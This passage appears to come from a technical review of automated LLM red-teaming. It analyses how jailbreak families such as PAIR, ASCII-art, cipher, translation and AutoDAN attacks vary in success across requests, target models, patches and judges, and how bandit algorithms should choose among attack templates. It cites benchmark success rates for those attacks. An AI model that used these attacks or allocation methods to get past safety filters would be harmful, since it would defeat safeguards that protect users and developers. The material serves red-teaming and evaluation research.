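Results from the red-teaming systems described so far cannot show whether attacks in one family succeed equally often. Other tests on language models, most from 2025 and 2026, give several reasons to doubt that they do.

### The same attack works on some requests and not on others

A template's average success rate over many requests can hide large differences between them. *AdversaBench* (Khandelwal, 2026) used five operators to rewrite 45 ordinary tasks, then had three judge models check whether Llama 3.1 8B still met each task's requirements. One operator, which adds a misleading constraint, had an average reward of 1.00 on reasoning and tool-use tasks but 0.33 on strict instruction-following tasks.

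These figures come from few attempts against a deliberately weak target. The published counts cover only 30 of the 45 tasks, and in them the operator succeeded in nine of 16 attempts. But none of the nine successes came from an instruction-following task, so the direction of the difference is fairly clear.

With average success rates of 1.00 on reasoning tasks and 0.33 on instruction-following tasks, a template paired with eight reasoning tasks and two instruction-following tasks would have an expected success rate of 0.87. With two reasoning tasks and eight instruction-following tasks, the same template would have an expected rate of 0.46. Two identical attacks can therefore have very different success rates if the program pairs them with different requests.

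The type of harmful request has a similar effect. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, sent 264 harmful requests to eight open-weight models, first unaltered and then wrapped in eleven attacks. The attacks raised the share of unsafe answers about violent crime from 1.6% to 16.7%, but lowered the share for sexual content from 20.3% to 17.7%. The researchers attribute this to models refusing unaltered requests about violent crime most reliably, which leaves the most refusals for an attack to overcome.

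These are averages over all eleven attacks, so they cannot show whether two attacks of the same kind work on different subjects. Showing this would require a table of success rates by attack and subject. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) describes a testing platform that draws charts of this kind, including one for every pairing of an attack type with a way of transforming the text.

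An attack's effect also depends on what else is in the prompt. *AutoRedTeamer* (Zhou, Wu et al., 2025) describes a system that combines known attacks and records how well each combination works. Against Llama 3.1 70B, an attack that draws sensitive words as ASCII art had a success rate of 0.32 to 0.40 by itself, depending on the test. A human expert's jailbreak had a success rate of 0.63, and the two together reached 0.83. A family defined as "attacks that use ASCII art" would therefore include attacks with success rates of 0.40 and 0.83.

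### One strong attack in a weak family

MEAN can underrate a family with one strong template, especially if the other templates almost never work. If nine templates have a success rate of 0.02 and the tenth has a rate of 0.60, the family averages 0.078 when all ten are used equally, so MEAN favors a family whose templates all have a rate of 0.20.

A few more attempts on the family would correct the mistake. After two attempts with each template, the weak family has an expected 1.6 successes in 20 attempts. About six further attempts, all with the strong template, would raise its expected observed success rate to 0.20. But the strong template has a 0.16 probability of failing both of its first two attempts, and a policy that then leaves the family may not return for a long time.

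Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, measured a similar pattern within one attack. The attack teaches the target a substitution code through worked examples and then sends the harmful request in that code. They tried 36 settings once each on 100 requests, varying the number of examples and the number of letters the code leaves unchanged. Against Mistral-7B, the average success rate across settings was 15.9% and the best was 81%. MEAN would rank these 36 settings below a family in which every attack works 20% of the time.

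The best setting and the five closest to it leave all 26 letters unchanged, so they do not encode the request. Those six settings average 66%, and the other 30 average 6%. A red-teamer who filed all 36 under "ciphers" would have put two different attacks in one family.

### Patches can stop one attack or the whole family

A developer who notices an attack may block only its exact wording or all similar attacks. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) compared several defences against six attack strategies. Each defence received a few successful attacks and many imitations written by a language model. One defence used text-matching rules, and another retrained a model that screens incoming prompts.

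Given one example of each strategy, the matching rules and the retrained screen each cut the success rate of further attacks of the same kind by a factor of more than 15. Against new variants, such as a different cipher, the matching rules lost much more of their effect than the retrained screen, which still reduced success rates by 93.6% on average.

Suppose a family of ten templates has a shared success rate of 0.30, and a policy has recorded 30 successes in 100 attempts across the family. A broad patch then cuts every template's rate by 93.6%, to about 0.02. The templates still share a rate, but the policy's record is out of date, and the observed rate takes about 250 more attempts to fall to 0.10. A flat policy that relies on observed rates needs about as many, with roughly 25 more attempts for each of the ten templates.

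A narrow patch that blocks one of a family's ten templates raises the family's width from zero to 0.30. A policy that uses the templates equally is barely affected, because the family's average success rate falls only from 0.30 to 0.27. But complete pooling also allows a policy to rely on one template. If the patch blocks that template, the new failures count against the whole family, and the policy may abandon nine templates that still work. Clus-UCB with a width limit of 0.05 could make the same error.

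These calculations are illustrations, but Zhou and colleagues measured how unevenly general-purpose defences affect different attacks. The table gives the attacks' success rates against Llama 3.1 70B. PAIR uses a language model to refine a prompt repeatedly, and the in-context attack gives the target model examples of harmful answers.

| Defence | PAIR | Typed pictures | In-context attack |
|---|---|---|---|
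| None | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| Optimised safety text (RPO) | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Examples of refusals (ICD) | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.27 |
| Random changes to the prompt (SmoothLLM) | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.29 |

Without a defence, PAIR succeeds much more often than typed pictures, but with RPO it succeeds less often. The success rates of typed pictures and the in-context attack differ by 0.03 without a defence and by 0.11 with ICD.

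A campaign can also trigger a patch that makes its own recorded success rates outdated. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) describes an evaluation in which the developer patches the target every 24 hours, or sooner if a red-teamer gets a set number of requests fulfilled. If that number were 20, a template with a success rate of 0.30 would trigger a patch after about 67 attempts, and the most successful family would be the first to lose its advantage.

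### Judges make more mistakes on some families

Suppose a judge catches 90% of true successes in every family but raises false alarms at different rates. Family A has a true success rate of 0.02, and the judge wrongly flags 10% of its failures. Family B has a true rate of 0.10, and the judge wrongly flags 1%. The measured rates are

- 0.90 × 0.02 + 0.10 × 0.98 = 0.116 for A, and
- 0.90 × 0.10 + 0.01 × 0.90 = 0.099 for B.

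A policy that learns these measured rates perfectly will choose A and get a fifth as many true successes. Any false-alarm rate above about 8.3% on family A reverses the order.

Attacks can affect a judge's errors through the answers they produce. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that strings of nonsense characters may confuse the target into giving incoherent answers that common judges misclassify as harmful. Such errors can distort comparisons even when the judge's overall accuracy is the same in both cases. In one of their examples, a judge is right 80% of the time on each of two targets with a true success rate of 0.50, but the measured rates are 0.60 and 0.46. The same arithmetic applies to two families of attacks.

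In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) scored eight attacks on three small models with three judges: a keyword rule that counts any answer without a refusal phrase as a success, a trained classifier, and a language model with written criteria. The table shows the percentage of requests for which each judge counted the attack as a success, for three of the attacks.

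| Attack | Keyword rule | Classifier | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into less common languages | 96.0 | 62.7 | 2.7 |
| Nested fictional scenario | 66.0 | 0.0 | 37.3 |
| Persuasion | 62.0 | 6.7 | 52.7 |

A policy that used the keyword rule would put most of its attempts into translation, which the language-model judge ranked last of the eight attacks. The disagreement alone does not show which judge is wrong, but the researchers also read one selected answer to each of the 50 translated requests sent to Vicuna, one of the three targets. The keyword rule had counted the attack as successful on all 50 requests, but in 31 cases the model had only translated the request back into English.

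Maple, Yucel and colleagues measured their judge's errors using 859 answers with human labels. The judge missed 16.4% of the unsafe answers and wrongly flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. If those rates had held throughout the benchmark, even an attack that never worked would have had a measured success rate of 37.9%. But the highest average for any category of attack was 35.7%, and the average over all attacks was 18.7%. So the judge's error rates must have been quite different on the benchmark's answers, which is direct evidence that they depend on the mix of answers. The researchers warn that errors may vary between attacks, and they left one attack out of the results because of a limitation in the judge.

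### A grouping learned on one target may not fit another

Two of the attacks that Nguyen and colleagues tested illustrate the risk. AutoDAN evolves its prompts through random changes and selection, while the rewriting attack rephrases a request until the target stops refusing. These are their success rates under the language-model judge, each from 50 requests:

| Attack | Llama 2 7B | Vicuna 7B | Qwen3 8B |
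|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN | 0.00 | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| Rewriting | 0.00 | 0.64 | 0.04 |

On the third target, one attack succeeds more than ten times as often as the other. A red-teamer with results from only the first two targets would have good reason to put both attacks in one family.

The overall level of success also changes with the target. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) tested more than 600 pairs of attacker and target models, using 29 targets and four methods in which one language model writes attacks on another. Average success rose almost linearly with the attacker's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. For most targets, success fell sharply once the target's score passed the strongest attacker's. Four early Llama models were much harder to break than their scores would predict, so capability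 is not the only influence.

Because the researchers kept only the best result among the attack methods for each pair, their study shows how much the success rate can vary, but not whether the ranking of the attacks changes. An earlier version, *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming* (2025), models the log-odds of success, log(p/(1 − p)), as a linear function of the capability gap between attacker and target.

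Suppose that moving to a weaker target adds the same amount to every attack's log-odds of success. Attacks with equal rates would still have equal rates, and the order of the families would not change, but a family could exceed its width limit. For example, two templates with rates of 0.02 and 0.05 on a strong target fit within a limit of 0.05. If the log-odds of both rise by 3, the rates become 0.29 and 0.51, which are too far apart for that limit.

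The success rates of real attacks do not all shift by the same amount from one model to another. In tests by Maple, Kumar and Tapwal, the setting that broke Mistral-7B on 81% of requests broke Llama 3.1 8B on 1%, while the same setting with one more worked example reached 17%. In the MLCommons benchmark, the eleven attacks raised the share of unsafe answers by about 21 percentage points on average for the three smallest models, but lowered it for Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6.

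One possible reason is that some attacks require the target to decode or follow a transformed request. A weak model may fail to understand it, a stronger one may understand and comply, and a model with suitable safety training may recognise the trick and refuse. Role-play does not require this, so its success rate need not change in the same way as a cipher's. Maple, Yucel and colleagues suggest that this may explain the low success of encoding attacks, but their results cannot rule out errors by the judge as the cause.

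### Equal averages can hide success on different requests

A policy that counts successes would rate two templates with a success rate of 0.20 equally, even if one can break more requests than the other. Suppose the first always works on the same 20 of 100 requests and never on the others, while the second has a 0.20 chance on every request. After five attempts per request, the first has broken 20 requests and the second about 67.

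Chouldechova and colleagues observed a milder version of this when they sent 100 unaltered harmful requests to Llama 2 models and varied the randomness of the answers. The average success rate of a single attempt stayed near 0.20 except at the highest settings. More randomness made many requests less likely to succeed, but it gave a small chance to others that had almost none, so the share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 attempts rose. The experiment changed the target's settings rather than the attack, but changing the template could have the same effect.

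Maple, Kumar and Tapwal compared three PAIR templates that persuade the target through role-play, logical argument or appeals to authority. With up to three rounds of refinement against Mistral-7B, the templates succeeded on 53%, 55% and 69% of requests. For 88% of requests, at least one template succeeded. The researchers conclude that the templates work on different requests.

The 88% alone does not establish that. If the three templates had succeeded independently, together they would have broken 93% of requests (1 − 0.47 × 0.45 × 0.31). With a single round, the templates broke 19%, 17% and 24% individually and 48% together, close to the 49% expected from independent attempts. Running one template three times would also break more requests than running it once, so some of the extra coverage may come from repetition.

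### When an inexact grouping still helps

Several of these problems are just as serious for a flat policy, which also keeps outdated records after a patch, counts a judge's false alarms as successes, and counts repeated successes on the same few requests. Grouping adds the risk that one misleading result will change the estimates for a whole family. A flat policy's clearest advantage is finding a rare strong attack. After ten attempts with each template in the earlier example, the one with a rate of 0.60 averages six successes, while most of the others in its family have none.

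Grouping can still help when the success rates in a family differ. Suppose a policy has tried ten templates from one family equally often and has to estimate the success rate of each. The family's average is typically a more accurate estimate than a template's own observed rate if the standard deviation of the true rates is smaller than the standard error of the observed rate.

For example, suppose the success rates of the templates in a family average 0.20, with a standard deviation of 0.05. With ten attempts per template, estimating each template's rate from its own record gives a typical error of about 0.13, while using the family's average gives about 0.06. With 100 attempts per template, the errors are 0.04 and 0.05, so the separate records are slightly more accurate. Grouping these templates can therefore improve the estimates in a short campaign but make them less accurate in a long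 one.

An attack's broad category gives some information about how often it will succeed. In the MLCommons benchmark, role-play and template attacks produced unsafe answers 35.7% of the time, and attacks that wrap a request in a structured format did so 32.8% of the time. The rates for encoding tricks, direct commands to ignore the rules, and small changes to the text were between 12.0% and 14.9%. The subject of the request made less difference, with averages from 14.8% to 22.7%. But the benchmark has only eleven attacks in seven categories, so it provides little evidence of how much attacks in the same category differ.

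Zhou and colleagues also found that past results help in choosing an attack, even though an attack's effect varies between requests. Their system looks up similar earlier requests and the attacks that worked on them. Against GPT-4o, it had a success rate of 0.69 with this memory and 0.43 without it, compared with 0.12 for random selection. The memory also stores each attack's overall success rate, so the comparison does not show how much of the gain came from sharing results between similar requests.

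## Detecting a misleading grouping and limiting its cost

A red-teamer can compare the success rates of the templates in a family before relying on the grouping. Suppose a family has five templates, each with 20 attempts, and they succeed 1, 1, 2, 1 and 15 times. The pooled success rate is 0.20, but four of the templates have observed rates of 0.05 or 0.10, and the fifth has a rate of 0.75.

### A test for unequal rates

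The chi-square test asks how often chance alone would produce differences this large among templates with equal rates. For N attempts per template and a pooled rate of p, the statistic is

χ² = Σ (S_a − Np)² / (Np(1 − p)),

where S_a is the number of successes with template *a*. In the example, each template has four expected successes. The squared differences add up to 152 and the denominator is 3.2, so the statistic is 47.5. For five templates (4 degrees of freedom), equal rates would produce a value above 9.49 only 5% of the time, so the equal-rate assumption is untenable here.

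Without the fifth template, the statistic for the other four is 0.64, far below their threshold of 7.81. The red-teamer could therefore give the strong template its own family and keep the rest together. But a low value does not prove that the rates are equal, because one success in 20 attempts is compatible with any rate from about 0.001 to 0.25.

The 9.49 threshold is an approximation that becomes unreliable when templates have few expected successes. A program can instead shuffle the successes among the attempts many times and count how often the statistic is at least as high as the original. A team that tests ten families also needs a stricter threshold, because at the 5% level it would get at least one false alarm 40% of the time even if the templates within each family had equal success rates.

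### Why a policy's own records are poor evidence

The test assumes that the number of attempts per template does not depend on the results, but a bandit policy stops playing templates that start badly. Suppose several templates each have a success rate of 0.20, and a policy drops any that fail their first five attempts and gives the rest 20. The observed rates then average only 0.15, because the dropped templates get no further attempts that could raise their observed rates above zero.

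The policy also collects the least evidence where the red-teamer needs it most. If it abandons a strong template after two early failures, the test has only those two attempts to use and will probably miss that the template differs from its group.

A small fixed sample avoids both problems. Before the policy starts, the team makes the same number of attempts with every template, drawing the requests at random from one list. With five attempts each, a template with a success rate of 0.60 succeeds at least three times with probability 0.68, while one with a rate of 0.10 does so with probability below 0.01. For 100 templates, this sample takes 500 attempts, which is 5% of a budget of 10,000 but half of a budget of 1,000. The policy can use the results as its starting records.

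Testing during the run requires a stricter threshold. *A General Framework for Clustering and Distribution Matching with Bandit Feedback* (Yavas, Huang and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that chooses which arms to sample while it works out which ones have identical distributions. Its stopping rule controls the risk of error even though the sampling is adaptive. It compares how well separate rates and shared rates fit the results, using the same units of evidence as the divergence D.

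Suppose the red-teamer knows that exactly one of the five templates differs from the rest. The 100 results give 18.2 units of evidence that it is the fifth, but the rule requires 39.5 units for a 5% risk of error. If the observed rates stayed the same and each template were sampled equally, the method would need about 260 attempts to reach its threshold.

### Letting a bandit choose between two policies

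META, the algorithm by Bouneffouf and colleagues, switches between using the clusters and ignoring them, without testing the families. It treats two policies, HUCBC and HUCB, as the arms of another bandit. HUCBC uses both clusters and past results, while HUCB uses only past results. Before each attempt, META uses UCB to pick one of the two policies, which then picks the arm. If the clusters are misleading, HUCBC gets less reward and META uses it less and less often.

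Bouneffouf and colleagues tested META on choosing among more than 700 web servers, each with about 1,300 recorded response times. The aim was to keep total waiting time low. They grouped the servers in two ways, into five categories by average response time and into 17 by domain name, and supplied 200 past observations in total.

Over ten repetitions, HUCBC did best with the response-time groups, but HUCB beat it with the domain-name groups. META converged to the better policy in both cases.

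A red-teamer could not easily copy the successful grouping, because it sorted the servers by the quantity the policy had to learn, much like sorting templates by their success rates. Domain names, which are closer to the labels a red-teamer has before testing, such as "role-play" or "cipher", did not help here.

Past results were more useful in a simulation with 100 arms in ten clusters, where only a quarter of the arms had any, about ten each. They barely improved the flat policy but clearly improved the clustered one, because a few results for some arms add up to a useful record for a cluster. On a third problem, choosing among 15 dosage levels of the drug warfarin, past results from 1,500 patients helped more than the clusters did.

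META needs a long run to tell two policies apart. Suppose the clustered policy succeeds on 25% of attempts and the flat one on 20%. META would need about 1,840 attempts with the worse policy in a run of 10,000, by the same calculation that gave 115 attempts per inferior template for UCB. In a run of 1,000, it would divide its attempts almost evenly, which would produce about 25 fewer successes than using the better policy throughout and about 25 more than using the worse one. In a short campaign, META is therefore more useful for limiting the loss from a bad choice of policy than for finding out whether the families are good.

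These figures are also based on a fixed success rate for each policy, but both policies improve as they learn. Bouneffouf and colleagues prove that META's regret grows more slowly than the budget, but they assume that HUCBC meets Kocsis and Szepesvári's drift conditions. Shah and colleagues found an error in the argument for those conditions, so the experiments support META better than the theorem does.

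### Wrong width limits in Clus-UCB

Clus-UCB loses only some of its savings if a width limit β is too high, but a limit that is too low for the best cluster can make regret grow in proportion to the budget. Gore and Chaporkar explain this difference by separating the attempts with a weak arm made while the best arm's index is below that arm's true success rate from all the others. Their proof uses a width limit only to show that the first group is small, and that limit is the one for the best arm's cluster.

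An overestimated width therefore leaves the proof intact, and the policy still does better than KL-UCB, according to Gore and Chaporkar.

Underestimating the width of an inferior cluster can reduce regret, because the policy rejects the cluster sooner and the cluster contains no attack worth finding. In the simulation with rates of 0.41 to 0.43 in the inferior cluster, a width limit of 0.03 led to a regret of 51 log T from that cluster. By the same formula, lowering the limit to the true width of 0.02 reduces this regret to 41 log T. Setting the limit to zero, which is false, reduces it to 25 log T or less.

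The same mistake with the best cluster can be disastrous. Another simulation has two clusters, one with rates of 0.30 and 0.70 and the other with rates of 0.10, 0.20 and 0.80. The second cluster has a width of 0.70, but in one version the policy assumes the width is at most 0.20. If that were true, an arm with a rate of 0.10 would mean that no other arm in its cluster could reach 0.30.

Suppose the policy has tried the two weak siblings 20 times each by attempt 1,000, with results that match their true rates. Those results give 17.7 units of evidence against any sibling having a rate of 0.80, which exceeds the index's limit of 16.6. The best arm's index is then below that arm's true rate however often the arm succeeds, because its own results cannot cancel the evidence from its siblings. If the policy settles on the 0.70 arm instead, it loses 0.10 successes per attempt, or 100,000 over the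 million attempts in the simulation.

Learning the widths during the run would not solve this problem. Gore and Chaporkar argue that any ordinary bandit problem becomes a clustered one if the clusters can have any width, so the Lai-Robbins bound for flat policies applies again. A red-teamer who finds that nine templates in a family have a rate of 0.10 cannot rule out a rate of 0.60 for the tenth without already knowing something about how widely rates vary within the family. Partial pooling estimates this variation, but it relies on an assumed shape for the distribution of rates.

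### Forgetting old results

Records that were accurate before a patch can be wrong after it. The standard response is a sliding window, in which the policy uses only its most recent results. Wang and colleagues add one to UCB-g, their policy for groups whose arms depend on a shared parameter θ, and call the result SW-UCB-g.

The analysis assumes that θ changes by at most 1/τ per attempt. It also limits the share of the run in which two groups can have nearly equal best rewards, since a policy with a short memory cannot distinguish such groups. The best window is short enough to limit outdated results but long enough to leave sufficient results for a good estimate.

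They simulated four groups of four arms with τ = 1,000, so that θ could cross its range from 0 to 1 in 1,000 attempts. SW-UCB-g converged much faster than a flat policy with a sliding window. In long runs a window of 100 attempts did best, followed by 200 and then 500. By their theorem, the window for this problem should be even shorter, about 32 attempts. The theorem's bound on regret per attempt does not fall to zero as the run continues, because the policy has to keep relearning.

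A red-teamer can use a window without knowing how templates depend on θ. In the earlier example of a broad patch, a family's observed rate took about 250 more attempts to fall from 0.30 to 0.10. With a window covering the family's last 100 attempts, the same drop would take about 71.

Grouping templates into families makes short windows more practical. If a window of 100 attempts covers 100 templates evenly, a flat policy has one result per template, too few to estimate its success rate, while a clustered policy with ten equal families has ten results per family. If the templates in a family share a success rate, pooling therefore helps more when rates change than when they stay fixed.

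A patch can lower a success rate from 0.30 to 0.02 between two attempts, which violates the theorem's assumption of slow change. The window still discards the old results eventually, but a team that knows when the developer patched the target can do better by discarding the affected records at once. If the patch blocked only one template, a pooled window would still include that template's failures in the estimated rate for the whole family.

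### Learning the families from the results

A team that does not trust any grouping by wording or style could try to learn which templates have similar success rates. Yavas and colleagues' method requires the arms in a group to have identical distributions. In one test, it had to sort six arms into three pairs. As the allowed risk of error falls, the number of attempts it needs rises about 30% more slowly than with uniform sampling.

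The method compares all possible groupings, so its computing time rises steeply with the number of arms. Eight arms can be sorted into three groups in 966 ways, and each attempt takes about 2.6 seconds of computation. There are more than 10^93 ways to sort 100 templates into ten families.

*Online Clustering of Data Sequences with Bandit Information* (Chandran, Reddy and Bhashyam, 2025) allows the arms in a cluster to have different averages. The number of clusters must be known, and the gaps between clusters must be larger than the gaps between neighbours within them. For example, attacks with success rates of 0.10, 0.14 and 0.18 could form one cluster, and attacks with rates of 0.30 and 0.34 another. In the paper's tests, an earlier method designed for identical arms did poorly on clusters with unequal averages.

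Finding the clusters takes many attempts even in simple cases. One of their simulations has seven arms in three clusters, with normally distributed rewards of variance 1 and gaps of at least 1.5 between clusters. Their lower bound implies that any method needs at least 223 attempts on average to find these clusters with a 5% risk of error. Success rates of 0.10 and 0.30 are harder to separate, because they differ by only about half the standard deviation of a single result.

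The same reasoning gives a minimum number of attempts for the running example, where templates have a rate of either 0.30 or 0.10. To sort them correctly with a 5% risk of error, a method needs at least 23 attempts on average with each of the 90 inferior templates and 17 with each of the ten good ones. That makes about 2,200 attempts, more than twice the smaller budget. By then the team already knows which templates are good, so knowing the families would save no further attempts on that target. Learning the families could help only if they also held for later targets, and tests on language models give reason to doubt that they do.

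Pesquerel, Saber and Maillard (2021), in *Stochastic bandits with groups of similar arms*, study a less ambitious approach in which the policy doesn't have to output the groups. Its only prior information is that every arm belongs to a group of at least q arms with the same average reward. The paper derives a lower bound on long-run regret for this setting.

The assumption is natural if some features of an arm have no effect. If a template comes in four languages and three layouts, and neither affects its success, at least 12 versions share each rate. But the assumption rules out a single template that is better than all the rest.

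### Matching remedies to failures

| Failure | Remedy | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| One strong template in a weak family | A fixed sample from every template, then a test for unequal rates | Can use much of a small budget |
| Rates that vary more than expected | A generous width limit in Clus-UCB | Saves fewer attempts |
| Families that carry no information, or no longer fit a new target | META | Needs thousands of attempts to identify the better policy |
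| Rates that change during the run | A sliding window, or a reset after a known patch | Leaves fewer results for each estimate |
| No families to start from | Learning them from the results | Usually costs more than it saves on one target |

None of these remedies corrects for a judge that makes more mistakes on some families than on others. Suppose five templates never work, but the judge wrongly flags 10% of the target's answers to each. All five would have a measured success rate of 0.10 and would usually pass the test for equal rates. META would favour whichever policy collected more false alarms, and a sliding window would replace old false alarms with new ones. The team therefore has to check some verdicts by hand. In the example that opened this section, a person could read all 15 answers that the judge counted as successes for the fifth template.

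The remedies also don't account for which requests an attack succeeds on. To measure how much two templates' successes overlap, a red-teamer has to try both on the same requests and compare the outcomes for each request.
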